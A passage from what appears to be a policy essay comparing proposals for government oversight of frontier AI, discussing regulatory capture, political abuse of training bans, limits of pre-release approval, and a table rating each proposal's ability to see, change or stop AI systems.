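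Amodei's interest in the rules doesn't make them bad. A waiting period sets back the leading company more than most if it delays that company's next model while others catch up. A law could exempt small developers until their models reach a set level of capability. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if the final rules required a licence that only today's leading companies could realistically obtain, or if company staff wrote the tests. Congress could reduce both dangers by having government engineers write the tests and publish the criteria.

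State abuse is harder to prevent by design. In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down two models, and the Pentagon had already tried to punish the company for limiting military use. A government that can block training could threaten a developer whose model gives unwelcome answers about the president. Congress might once have given the power to an independent commission, but on 29 June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect the leaders of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo recounts. The proposed regulators would sit in the Commerce Department anyway. Published reasons and quick access to a court, like those Britain gives designated suppliers, would partly substitute for an independent commission.

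Most of these powers also apply before a model reaches the public. Approval before release wouldn't have caught the hypothetical vendor's overnight update, which changed a small scoring model that no frontier AI law would cover. Requiring approval for every later change as well could even make a running system more dangerous. If X had needed to wait 30 days for approval before stopping Grok from undressing people in images, the images would have continued for another month.

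### What each proposal would achieve

The entries for proposals that are not yet in force assume that legislators adopt them as described.

| Proposal | See | Change | Stop | In time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | Yes, for designated services | Yes, by direction | A service or feature, but rarely the whole supplier | Days, once officials know of a fault | Supervision fees; a hasty order could disrupt many banks |
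| EU's DORA | Yes, for designated suppliers | By recommendation | Through the banks, as a last resort | Months | Supervision fees; banks may lose a service they need |
| Staged updates and automatic limits | The measures chosen in advance | Back to the old version | Yes, automatically | Yes, for faults those measures detect | Slower safety fixes; false alarms |
| Public engineers | Yes, with access | Only with legal or contractual power | Only with legal or contractual power | Hours to weeks | Salaries |
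| Publicly built systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Minutes, if officials act | Weaker models; no supplier to refuse an abusive use |
| Caputo's reforms | Yes, through dossiers | Agencies must justify material updates | Through a court | Before an update, but late for an unnoticed fault | Slower safety fixes; judges may trust weak audits |
| Regulatory markets | Yes, for the private regulator | If its licence allows | If its licence allows | Possibly minutes | Fees; lenient regulators may attract clients |
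| EU AI Office | On request | By order to the developer | By restriction or recall | Weeks to months | Delayed releases; mistaken recalls |
| White House accord | Auditors, as far as companies allow | Only the company | Only the company | Minutes, if the company acts | Audit fees; false reassurance |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Through evaluations, and from inside under SAFE AI | Mostly by refusing approval or a release | Dangerous models | Mostly before release | Slower safety fixes if updates need approval; political misuse |
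| Amodei's plan | Yes, from inside laboratories | By setting conditions for training | Risky training | Before a stronger model builds the next | Slower progress; advantages for established companies; political misuse |
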